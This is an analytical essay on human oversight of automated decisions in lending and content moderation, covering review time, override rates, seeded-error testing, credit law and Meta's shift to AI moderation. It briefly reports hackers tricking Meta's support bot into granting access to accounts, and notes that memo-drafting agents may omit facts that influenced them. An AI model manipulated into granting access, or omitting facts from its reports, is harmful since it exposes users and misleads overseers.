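In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the reviewer's predicament in industrial plants and aircraft. A company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. Like the Air France pilots, the operator gets little practice but has to take over when the job is hardest. Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated system may do it well because they learned the job by hand, which their successors won't have done.

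A bank that tests its reviewers in the first year of automation is testing people who used to be loan officers. A good result is weak evidence of how well the people who hold the job in ten years will exercise judgment.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, by Budzyń and colleagues, suggests that experienced people can lose skill within three months of starting to work with AI. Doctors at four centres had begun using AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

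The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be chance, but the study was observational. It compared different patients before and after, and the centres were carrying out many more examinations by the end, so fatigue may explain part of the fall. The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, because the AI may find growths that doctors miss. The fall matters here because a reviewer is useful mainly when the machine is wrong, and must then rely on unaided skill.

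The bank can protect some of that skill by giving each reviewer a few files a week to decide without a proposal. This takes time, but it also produces data the bank needs for one of the tests below.

### Forty-three seconds a case

Suppose a lender has 10,000 proposals a day and 20 reviewers, each of whom can spend six hours on them:

20 × 6 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 10,000 = 43.2 seconds per case.

If a proper review takes ten minutes, the team can do 720 a day, or about 7% of the 10,000. Reviewing them all properly would take 278 people.

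The reviewers could divide their time unevenly, spending ten seconds on each of 9,500 routine files and still having more than eleven minutes for each of the other 500. This works only if the 500 include the files with wrong proposals. If 500 of the 10,000 proposals are wrong and the lender's method of picking files finds 200 of them, the other 300 get ten seconds each. The lender would therefore have to test its method of picking files as carefully as it tests its reviewers, especially if the same model does the picking.

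In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue that when AI agents produce a company's software and an engineer approves each change, approval becomes a ritual beyond a certain volume. The engineer can understand every change as long as the number of decisions that need approval in a given period (*G*) is no larger than the number a person can properly verify (*H*). Once *G* exceeds *H* by a large enough factor, the engineer doesn't have time to understand any of the changes and approves whatever has passed the automated tests.

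Romanchuk and Bondar use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a situation in which someone has made a decision, but nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. They think adding automated tests makes this worse, because engineers then have more passing results to rely on but no more time to read the code.

They offer no data and derive the conclusion from five conditions:

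- The volume of decisions can outgrow any fixed capacity to review them.
- Each decision needs a person's formal approval.
- Nobody is responsible for decisions in batches.
- The organisation favours speed over depth.
- Authority attaches to each decision separately.

The first condition fits software well, since a company can start a thousand more agents overnight. It fits lending less well, because a bank gets only as many applications as people send. The bank could hire 278 reviewers if it wanted to. Its limit is therefore mostly cost, and calling that limit structural understates the responsibility of the people who set the budget.

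The third and fifth conditions are only partly true of British banks, where a named senior manager already answers for a whole area of business. The argument also depends on treating individuals separately. If List is right that a bank is an agent in its own right, the bank might have both the authority and the understanding, with the understanding spread across its staff. That would help only if the bank could assemble that understanding when a court or regulator asked for it.

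The claim that real review disappears abruptly is weaker still. Romanchuk and Bondar assert a threshold but don't derive it from the conditions, and reviewers who skim 9,500 files so that they can read 500 still do some real review, even though they average 43 seconds a file. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit their argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong. A bank might reply that it can reverse a refusal on appeal, but that won't help a baker whose oven fails in the meantime.

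If a manager must approve 500 files a day, their signature on any one file is poor evidence that they understood it. Romanchuk and Bondar add that ordinary records look the same whether the reviewer studied a case or glanced at it. They say an institution can respond by reducing the volume, making someone responsible for whole batches or for the system, or openly letting the system decide and accepting liability for the results. An institution that does none of these should at least measure what its reviewers are doing.

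### Time per case and override rate

The simplest measure is the time spent on each case. The bank should first time some experienced officers as they decide files from scratch, then compare those times with the review logs. If the officers usually needed ten minutes and half of all reviews last less than thirty seconds, the reviewers in those cases cannot have done the same job. The bank should look at the whole distribution, since a few very long reviews can raise the average and hide many short ones. It should also check which documents each reviewer opened. Journalists have reported review times of seconds for health-insurance denials at Cigna and for air strikes.

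A long review proves much less, because the file may have stayed open during lunch.

The next measure is the override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers change. An override rate near zero is a warning sign, and Green notes that some regulators' guidance says to treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. But a higher rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose 500 of 10,000 proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of those but also reverse 1% of the correct ones. They catch 150 wrong proposals and miss 350, and 95 of their 245 overrides are mistakes.

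Override rate = (150 + 95) ÷ 10,000 = 2.45%

Wrong after review = (350 + 95) ÷ 10,000 = 4.45%

The reviewers change 245 decisions, which looks like active supervision, but they reduce the number of wrong decisions only from 500 to 445. Other teams could have exactly the same override rate with very different results:

| Team | Wrong proposals corrected | Correct proposals reversed | Override rate | Wrong after review |
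|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses only wrong proposals | 245 | 0 | 2.45% | 2.55% |
| The reviewers above | 150 | 95 | 2.45% | 4.45% |
| Picks files at random | 12 | 233 | 2.45% | 7.21% |

If a manager sets a target for overrides, reviewers may reverse a few decisions at random, because that is the quickest way to meet it.

The same arithmetic shows when review starts to do harm. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct ones that they reverse. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, which means that

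*p* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

With *c* at 30% and *f* at 1%, this comes to about 3.2%. If the provider improves the model so that only 2% of proposals are wrong, then in every 10,000 proposals the same reviewers will correct 60 wrong ones and spoil 98 correct ones. They are no worse at the job, but they now add more errors than they remove. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A lender might reasonably accept a few more mistaken approvals to prevent mistaken refusals, and should then count the two separately.

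### Seeded errors and blind re-decisions

To estimate *c* and *f*, the bank has to know the right answer in advance for some files. It can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in a reviewer's queue and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airport security has long used this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags.

The bank could take old files that several senior officers agree on, change the names and figures that would identify the customer, and attach a wrong proposal. Some should be wrongful refusals and others wrongful approvals, because a reviewer may be good at spotting only one kind. In a few files, the correct decision should depend on a document that contradicts the summary, to test whether anyone opens it. The bank also needs altered files with correct proposals, both to measure *f* and to stop reviewers from recognising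 a test by its format. It must remove all the test files before they trigger a letter or a payment.

Seeding more errors makes the estimated catch rate more precise. If a team catches 15 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 44%. If it catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to about 24% to 37%. Two hundred errors are enough to judge a team, but the bank would need months of data to judge each reviewer fairly.

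Seeding too many errors makes reviewers look better than they are. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If 1% of the bank's real proposals are wrong but 10% of those in the test queue are, the test is easier than the reviewers' usual work. Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Ghanem proposed a ratio of missed real errors to missed seeded ones for automated checkers, and it would work equally well for people.

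A blind re-decision shows how much the model's proposal influences the reviewer. The bank takes files that the model proposes to refuse and divides them at random between two groups of officers, only one of which sees the proposal. Suppose the officers who see it approve 4 out of 200, and those who don't approve 24 out of 200. Seeing the proposal then probably changed about 20 outcomes. Several months after a manager confirms a proposal, the bank could also ask that manager to decide the same file again without seeing the proposal.

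This doesn't establish who was right, since the first group may have avoided 20 bad loans by following the model. To find out, the bank must either have someone senior rework the disputed files or approve a few of them and see whether the customers repay. If most of the disputed refusals were correct, the officers were deferring to good advice. Their decisions may be accurate, but the bank can no longer truthfully call them an independent check.

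Making 100 blind decisions a day, at ten minutes each, would occupy almost three of the lender's 20 reviewers. But blind decisions can improve the review itself. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The lender could work this way on its highest-stakes files, which would keep reviewers in practice and steadily supply test data.

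### What disagreeing costs the reviewer

A reviewer with enough time and skill can still go along with the model because disagreeing takes more work. The Home Office, for example, requires officials to explain their decision only when they reject IPIC's proposal, and Allegheny County has required written reasons and a supervisor's approval for some overrides. Such rules may still be justified, because they can prevent careless or biased reversals.

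The bank should measure how long it takes to accept and to reject a proposal in its software. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes eight minutes, a manager with two hundred files a day has time to reject very few. The bank could also require a short reason for a random sample of acceptances, which would narrow the difference in effort and show whether reviewers can explain why they agreed.

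It should then check whether the people who disagreed most with the model lost bonuses because they handled fewer files, how often a supervisor restored the model's proposal, and whether anyone checked who had been right. The bank can easily trace a bad loan to the reviewer who approved it against the model's advice, but it never finds out when a reviewer confirms a wrongful refusal, because the baker goes elsewhere. A reviewer who understands this will lean towards confirming refusals without being told to.

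Seeded errors can also help show whether reviewers privately spot errors but confirm the proposals anyway. If they do, the bank has a problem with incentives that more training won't solve. An anonymous survey straight after a round of testing could reveal this by asking each reviewer for the last proposal they thought was wrong and what they did about it.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

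Someone might accept all this evidence and still want a human involved in the decision. A person who loses a benefit or a home loan may reasonably want another person to consider her situation, whether or not this reduces errors. Green acknowledges this argument and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. He also cites the philosophical view that treating someone justly as an individual requires human judgment when a decision involves ethics or context.

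The argument is good, but it demands a lot of the reviewer, and a manager who confirms the baker's file in a minute without speaking to her meets none of its requirements. If review is meant to respect her dignity, she must be able to put her case to someone who listens before the decision is final. If it is meant to preserve discretion, the reviewer must be allowed to depart from the model's result for a reason missing from the model's data, such as the roadworks, and be able to check that the reason is true. If it is meant to make the bank answerable, the reviewer must be able to explain the refusal without a template and answer questions about it.

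A reviewer's discretion also conflicts with the reason for buying the software. Green's example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can only support a result the judge would have reached anyway. Green would prefer to make agencies justify an algorithm publicly before they use it.

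A bank can avoid some of this conflict by deciding in advance what reviewers may use their discretion for. They might be free to consider facts missing from the model's data, but not to change the weight it gives to a missed payment. The bank can then check how often reviews record such a fact. If none of the last 500 did, reviewers aren't using that discretion in practice. The bank should also compare overrides across groups of customers, since the judges' harsher treatment of Black defendants was an exercise of discretion too.

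Hearing refused applicants may take less time than it seems. The lender's 20 reviewers give 43 seconds to each of 10,000 files a day. If they spent that time on 20-minute conversations instead, they could hold 360 a day, enough for 12% of refused applicants if the lender refuses 3,000 a day. Fewer might ask for a conversation. But Green warns that a right to human review on request puts the burden on people who have already suffered the harm, many of whom don't know about it or can't pursue it. The lender therefore shouldn't treat a low number of requests as proof that its refusals are fair, and it could call some of the refused applicants itself.

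## Credit underwriting, from scorecards to AI agents

A lender that talked to applicants before refusing them would be reviving a practice the industry began to give up in the late 1950s, when the American firm Fair, Isaac started selling credit scorecards. A scorecard awards points for facts such as years in a job and adds them up. Scorecards automated one role, estimating risk, and a loan officer could still overrule the score.

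Mortgage approval followed in the 1990s. In February 1993 Countrywide, then a large American lender, started using a rule-based program that read facts from the application, credit report and appraisal. It either approved the loan or sent the file to a human underwriter, so only a person could refuse a loan. Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995), in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*, reported that the program processed more than 8,500 loans a month and that the loans it approved needed no further review.

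Two years later Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, released their own systems. These also sent doubtful cases to people, but they made it riskier for lenders to disagree with the software. When Fannie Mae's software approved a loan and the data were accurate, Fannie Mae waived some of the promises about the underwriting that it normally required from the lender. An underwriter who approved a loan without the software's support exposed the lender to a risk that it could otherwise avoid.

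Applicants gained from this step too. Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, found that automated underwriting predicted default better than human underwriters and approved more borrowers, especially those whom lenders had underserved. The study came largely from Freddie Mac, which had built the system, but earlier research had already given good reason to distrust underwriters' discretion. Using applications from 1990, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants about 28% of the time, compared with an expected 20% for white applicants with the same characteristics.

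### Deriving reasons from a scorecard

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have required American lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. A lender must state the principal reasons and can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

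Suppose the baker had applied to an American lender whose scorecard has a pass mark of 620. Under the commentary, the lender could choose its reasons for refusing her by comparing her points on each factor with either the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Difference | Average, all applicants | Difference |
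|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years trading | 150 | 140 | +10 | 145 | +5 |
| Past repayments | 170 | 150 | +20 | 165 | +5 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 95 | 108 | −13 | 130 | −35 |
| Recent takings | 90 | 115 | −25 | 117 | −27 |
| Recent loan applications | 106 | 109 | −3 | 113 | −7 |
| Total | 611 | 622 | −11 | 670 | −59 |

Her biggest shortfall is in recent takings when she is compared with applicants who just passed, but in her use of credit when she is compared with all applicants. If the lender's letter gave only one reason, that reason would depend on which comparison the lender had chosen. A letter giving three reasons would list the same three under either comparison, but in a different order.

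She would learn from either list that her takings had counted against her, and she could reply that the roadworks had caused them to fall. Anyone with the scorecard could also check the letter by hand.

### Approval without an underwriter

Machine learning let lenders remove the underwriter from most loans. Upstart (2026), an American company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans are "fully automated, with no human intervention by Upstart". For personal loans, the automation runs from the first rate request until the lender pays out the money. For car loans and home-equity credit lines, it stops at approval, partly because some local rules require a person to act before the lender pays.

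The 90% figure counts only loans that customers received. Upstart arranged 1,497,149 loans in 2025, and 19.4% of the rate inquiries it considered legitimate led to a loan. That implies about 7.7 million inquiries, about 6.2 million of which didn't lead to a loan. Many of those people probably turned down an offer or borrowed elsewhere rather than being refused. But the 90% figure doesn't show how many refusals a person reviewed, which a regulator would need to know to tell whether people were still exercising judgment.

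Responsibility has also been divided between Upstart, which supplies the model, and a partner bank, which is the lender of record. This may change, because Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that the company expects its own national bank to become the main originator of its loans. Upstart would then make most of the loans itself and find it harder to blame a partner for a bad refusal. Outside investors would still buy the loans.

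### One refusal and three sets of reasons

With a scorecard, the lender can easily calculate the reasons for a decision because each factor adds its own points. In a machine-learning model, one factor's effect can depend on another, so the lender needs an attribution method, which divides a score among the factors that produced it.

Suppose a model gives a reference applicant 669 points. It would deduct 38 points for falling takings alone and 30 for heavy use of credit alone. But it treats the two as signs of the same trouble, so it deducts only 38 when both are present. It deducts another 20 for several recent loan applications, regardless of the other two problems. The baker has all three problems and scores 669 − 38 − 20 = 611.

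One method gives the reference applicant each problem separately and records how far her score falls. Another removes each problem separately from the baker's file and records how far the score rises. A third, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the problems in every order and averages the drop each one causes. Adding falling takings lowers the score by 38 points before heavy credit use is added and by 8 points after, an average of 23.

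| Method | Falling takings | Heavy credit use | Recent applications | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one problem to the reference applicant | 38 | 30 | 20 | Falling takings |
| Remove one problem from the baker's file | 8 | 0 | 20 | Recent applications |
| Shapley values | 23 | 15 | 20 | Falling takings |

All three calculations are correct. If the baker wants to know which single problem made the difference, the answer is her recent applications. Removing them would raise her score to 631, while removing the fall in takings would leave it at 619, one point short. A different reference applicant could change the results again.

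*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that popular explanation methods often disagreed on real data, including credit data, and that practitioners tended to settle the disagreements informally. Research by FinRegLab and Stanford in the same year, however, found that some tools could reliably identify features behind a refusal, although none was best for every task. A lender should therefore test and choose its method before it refuses any applicants, then record the choice in each file. Otherwise its staff could pick whichever explanation was easiest to defend.

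Lenders can't avoid the problem by using a standard list of reasons. In a circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on its sample form that don't accurately describe the refusal (CFPB, 2023). The bureau had already said in 2022 that a model's complexity doesn't excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. A circular is only the agency's reading of the law, and later leaders can withdraw it, but the duty itself comes from the Act and Regulation B.

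### Two European rulings

The Court of Justice of the EU has addressed the related question of whether a company that supplies a credit score also makes the lending decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, had scored an applicant whom a lender then refused. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its methods only in outline, treating the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

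The court rejected this in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would owe an explanation it might not have the information to give, while the agency that understood the score would owe none. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal.

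The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, and it sets no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on one. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. A lender can test whether this is true of its own decisions by having officers decide the same applications again without seeing the scores. If officers refuse nearly all low-scoring applicants when they can see the score but approve them when they can't, the agency has in effect been making the decision.

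The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how much different personal data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

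That suggestion is close to the method of removing one problem from the baker's file, so it would point to her recent applications. The American comparison with other applicants would more naturally point to her takings. Knowing both would help the baker, since she could wait before applying again and explain the roadworks.

### Discrimination that nobody intended

An accurate denial letter may still conceal discrimination, and a human underwriter may not prevent it. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. According to the state's attorney general, Earnest's model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A separate rule automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact.

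The state also alleged failures in the human part of the process, claiming that underwriters exercised discretion without adequate controls, that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary human decisions, and that some refusal letters gave inaccurate reasons. The case settled, so no court tested these allegations. If they were true, the underwriters and the model could not serve as independent checks on each other, because the model had learned from the same kind of decisions it was supposed to improve.

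Disparate impact mattered in the Earnest case because it doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. The CFPB has since removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B through a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in effect since 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a neutral factor now violates the regulation only if the lender intentionally designed or applied it as a proxy to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected trait.

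The bureau mainly argues that the Act's text doesn't authorise claims based on effects alone. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, and lacks the phrases about effects found in some other discrimination laws. Supporters of its position also argue that liability for statistical gaps pushes lenders to consider race when they design their models. A 2025 executive order makes the same argument about disparate impact in general.

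The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts had for 50 years read the Act as allowing disparate-impact claims. Congress modelled the Act on employment law, under which the Supreme Court had already accepted such claims. In 2015 the Court also accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law's text refers to the consequences of actions. The dispute is largely about whether the credit law's text does too. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court to strike down the new rule.

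The rule's practical effect depends on the loan. Cooley notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still impose disparate-impact liability. The Act covers mortgages but not the baker's oven loan, so she would have to rely on state law.

The change removes a protection that was well suited to learned models. Such a model can find that an applicant's college predicts default without anyone choosing college as a stand-in for race. A lender that never tested for this could still be liable under the old rule. Now, not having tested may help its defence, while a bad test result that it ignored might become evidence of intent. State law still gives many lenders a reason to test, but federal law now gives them some reason not to.

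The April rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. According to Cooley, decisions about where to advertise no longer count as discouragement by themselves. NCLC expects lenders to use targeted advertising to keep some groups from seeing their best offers. People who never see an offer don't receive a refusal or the reasons for one.

### Agents that write the credit memo

AI agents are now taking over work around the decision, such as collecting accounts, asking for missing documents and drafting the credit memo, the report that an underwriter or committee uses to decide. McKinsey's *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* (2025) describes a bank whose staff spent weeks on these memos, using at least ten data sources. In a trial, agents extracted the data, drafted sections and suggested follow-up questions. McKinsey, which sells this kind of project, estimated a potential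 productivity gain of 20% to 60%, but faster memos don't necessarily lead to better loans.

An agent could restore some of what the baker's bank lost when it replaced the clerk. It can read an email about roadworks, which the account feed couldn't capture. But it can leave the email out of the memo, and an underwriter who reads only the memo won't know about it. The agent's choice of facts might then have decided the application, even though its role would still be called drafting.

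The refusal letter also becomes harder to write. If a lender scores an application and then has an underwriter review it, Regulation B's commentary requires the stated reasons to come from whichever stage the applicant failed. When an underwriter refuses an applicant after reading an agent's memo, the letter must give the underwriter's actual reasons. Copying reasons from the memo is risky, because language models often leave out what influenced their output.

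American bank supervisors have so far given little firm guidance on such agents. Their main guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, dated from 2011 and called for testing, continued monitoring and "effective challenge" from people with the knowledge and standing to question a model, including one the bank had bought. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with two other agencies, including the OCC, which supervises national banks.

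The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these systems are new and change quickly. It also excludes deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance therefore covers a statistical scoring model but not the agent that prepares the memo around its score. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

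Two *American Banker* pieces disagree about how much this matters. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the risks of agents themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still need to govern it. The guidance supports the second view in a footnote, quoted in *SR 26-2 lands* by the software vendor Roval AI, that leaves banks' own risk management to determine the controls for excluded tools. The pace of change is a sensible reason not to write detailed rules, but leaving the controls to banks gives examiners little to enforce.

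In the autumn, state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received further guidance for examining AI, including a set of questions, documents and risk levels, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Later in September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies that had left AI agents out, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

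On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners that covers agents and mentions credit decisions. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new official term. OCC (2026) suggests judging a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

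A credit memo is hard to place in that comparison because it is internal drafting but may determine what the underwriter knows. An examiner who looked only at the agent's permissions could rate it as low risk. Comparing the memo with the original documents might show that the agent had left out the baker's explanation.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards or new expectations for banks and leaves their existing legal obligations unchanged. A lender that uses an agent must therefore still give the baker specific and accurate reasons, even though no federal supervisor has set a binding standard for how the agent should prepare her file.

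### Liability, records and judgment at each step

| Step | Legal responsibility | Audit trail | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points scorecard | Survived | Survived if the lender kept the card and the applicant's answers | Survived where officers could overrule the score |
| Automated mortgage approval | Survived towards the applicant; weakened towards the mortgage buyer | Survived if the lender kept the inputs and the rules | Lost for automatic approvals; survived for refusals |
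| Machine-learning approval | Mostly survived; weaker in the US for unintended discrimination outside housing | Survives only if the lender keeps the model version and attribution method | Lost for most loans at Upstart; its figures don't cover refusals |
| Agents that draft credit memos | Survives; the lender still owes accurate reasons | At risk unless the lender keeps what the agent read and left out | Survives only if the underwriter looks beyond the memo |

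Of these conditions, lenders have given up human judgment most readily, but they gave it up first for approvals. Returning to Countrywide's 1993 arrangement would restore human judgment for refusals. If the lender with 10,000 applications a day refuses 3,000, spending ten minutes on each refusal would take 500 hours a day, or about 83 reviewers instead of the 20 it has now. That would be expensive, but reviewing every application would take 278 reviewers.

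This would still leave mistaken approvals unchecked, and they can also do serious harm, because a borrower who can't repay may lose her home. Countrywide became notorious in the 2000s for mortgages that its customers couldn't afford. Its lending standards probably contributed more to that problem than its 1993 program did, but a lender that reserves its underwriters for refusals also needs to have them rework a random sample of approvals.

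## Content moderation, from flagging to appeals

Countrywide's program could approve a mortgage, but only a person could refuse one. Social media platforms instead automated the adverse decision first, which for them is removing a post. Posts stay up unless someone acts, so the platforms used software mostly to find and remove them.

The decision chain on a large platform starts with detecting a post that may break the rules. The platform then ranks it for review, decides whether to remove it, explains the removal to the user and hears any appeal. An earlier role, assessing whether a new feature will cause harm, affects how much there will be to moderate.

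Software took over much of the detection years ago. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, used AI to find spam and abuse while paying people at firms such as Accenture to review and remove posts. These reviewers couldn't read everything, so Meta also had to rank posts for review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta decided which posts got no human review partly by how serious a threat they were likely to pose and how many people would probably see them.

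Ranking reports is a sensible way to ration attention, but no one sees a report that ranks low enough. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, called the failure to evaluate its reports of hateful content a public safety concern. The ranking was in effect a decision to leave those posts up, although it was meant only to sort a queue.

### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

At YouTube, software took over much of the removing almost overnight. On 16 March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices, the company announced that software would remove some videos that a person would normally have reviewed first. This created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one part of a system and helps to show what that part was doing. YouTube's transparency reports give these approximate figures:

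| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 166,000 (2.7%) | 325,000 (2.9%) |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

YouTube's video removals nearly doubled, and so did the share of appeals that succeeded. Users appealed about the same proportion of removals as before, so the most likely explanation is that YouTube removed many more videos that broke no rule.

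This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing people with software. YouTube said it chose to accept more wrongful removals because, with fewer reviewers, it would otherwise have missed more harmful videos. The pandemic also changed what people uploaded, and the first-quarter figures include two weeks of the new arrangement. YouTube generally didn't issue strikes, the penalties that can lead to users losing their channel, for videos that nobody had reviewed. That gave users less reason to appeal, so the figures may understate the mistakes.

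YouTube could see the problem because people still heard the appeals. In September it told the Financial Times that it was bringing back more human reviewers. Facebook also lost reviewers that spring, but it couldn't always offer appeals, and its reports for the period show far fewer appeals. Someone who looked only at the number of successful appeals might have concluded that Facebook was making fewer mistakes.

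### Meta's 2026 plan

Six years later, Meta chose to make a similar change. In March, it announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). It promised to deploy the new systems once they consistently performed better than its existing methods. People would keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

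Meta had some good evidence for the change. In early tests, its automated systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. They also detected an account takeover from signs that might each look harmless to a reviewer: a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Automation can also spare people from looking at graphic material all day.

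In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, welcomed many of these aims. But they warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results.

By June, the change was well under way. *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, says that AI had replaced about 50% of human moderation and that Meta aimed to raise this to over 90% by late 2026. These figures come from a Financial Times report, but the entry's AI-generated summary omits an important limit. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the newspaper reported that language models had replaced half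 of all requests for human review, and that AI would handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content. The first figure does not mean that language models had taken over half of all moderation, because software already made many decisions without human review.

The newspaper's sources said the change would save billions of dollars, which Meta wanted for its AI investments. Meta denied this and cited quality instead. In its tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. The remaining mistakes could be concentrated in a few languages or kinds of joke, which an average wouldn't reveal.

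Meta employees described this kind of problem to the Guardian in November. They said that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes fixed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta replied with the same test averages and noted that users can appeal. The employees were anonymous and may have seen only the worst-affected teams, but their accounts could be true even if Meta's averages are accurate.

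Meta trained the models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, heise adds. If human reviewers decide fewer appeals, Meta will have fewer fresh human decisions for training and checking the models when slang changes.

### Explanations and new features

Meta is also automating explanations. Its AI support assistant, which it began rolling out globally in March, explains why Meta removed a post and how to appeal. It can also act on some requests, including password resets, so its support role includes deciding who can get into an account. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, recounts how hackers tricked Meta's support bot into giving them access to other people's accounts, in an attack that affected about 20,000 Instagram accounts.

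In 2025 Meta began to give AI much of the work of assessing privacy and integrity risks in new features. Particle.news' *Meta to automate 90% of risk assessments and launch AI ad tools* reports that Meta plans to automate up to 90% of these assessments, with people still reviewing novel or complex cases and more manual oversight for Europe.

Users can't appeal a risk assessment. If it misses that a new feature makes harassment easier, the mistake will show up months later as thousands of abusive posts. The people affected can report the posts but can't challenge the decision to launch the feature.

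### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms automate removals but regulates what they do afterwards. Suppose the baker advertises her cakes on Instagram, and Meta suspends her account for fraud.

Under Article 17, Meta must send her a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or rule Meta relied on, whether Meta used automated means, and how she can challenge the decision. Meta must also send the statement, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database.

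Article 20 gives her at least six months to complain to Meta free of charge. Meta must decide her complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". This rule applies only to complaints, so software alone can make the original decision. Neither this rule nor the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions specifies how much a human reviewer has to do.

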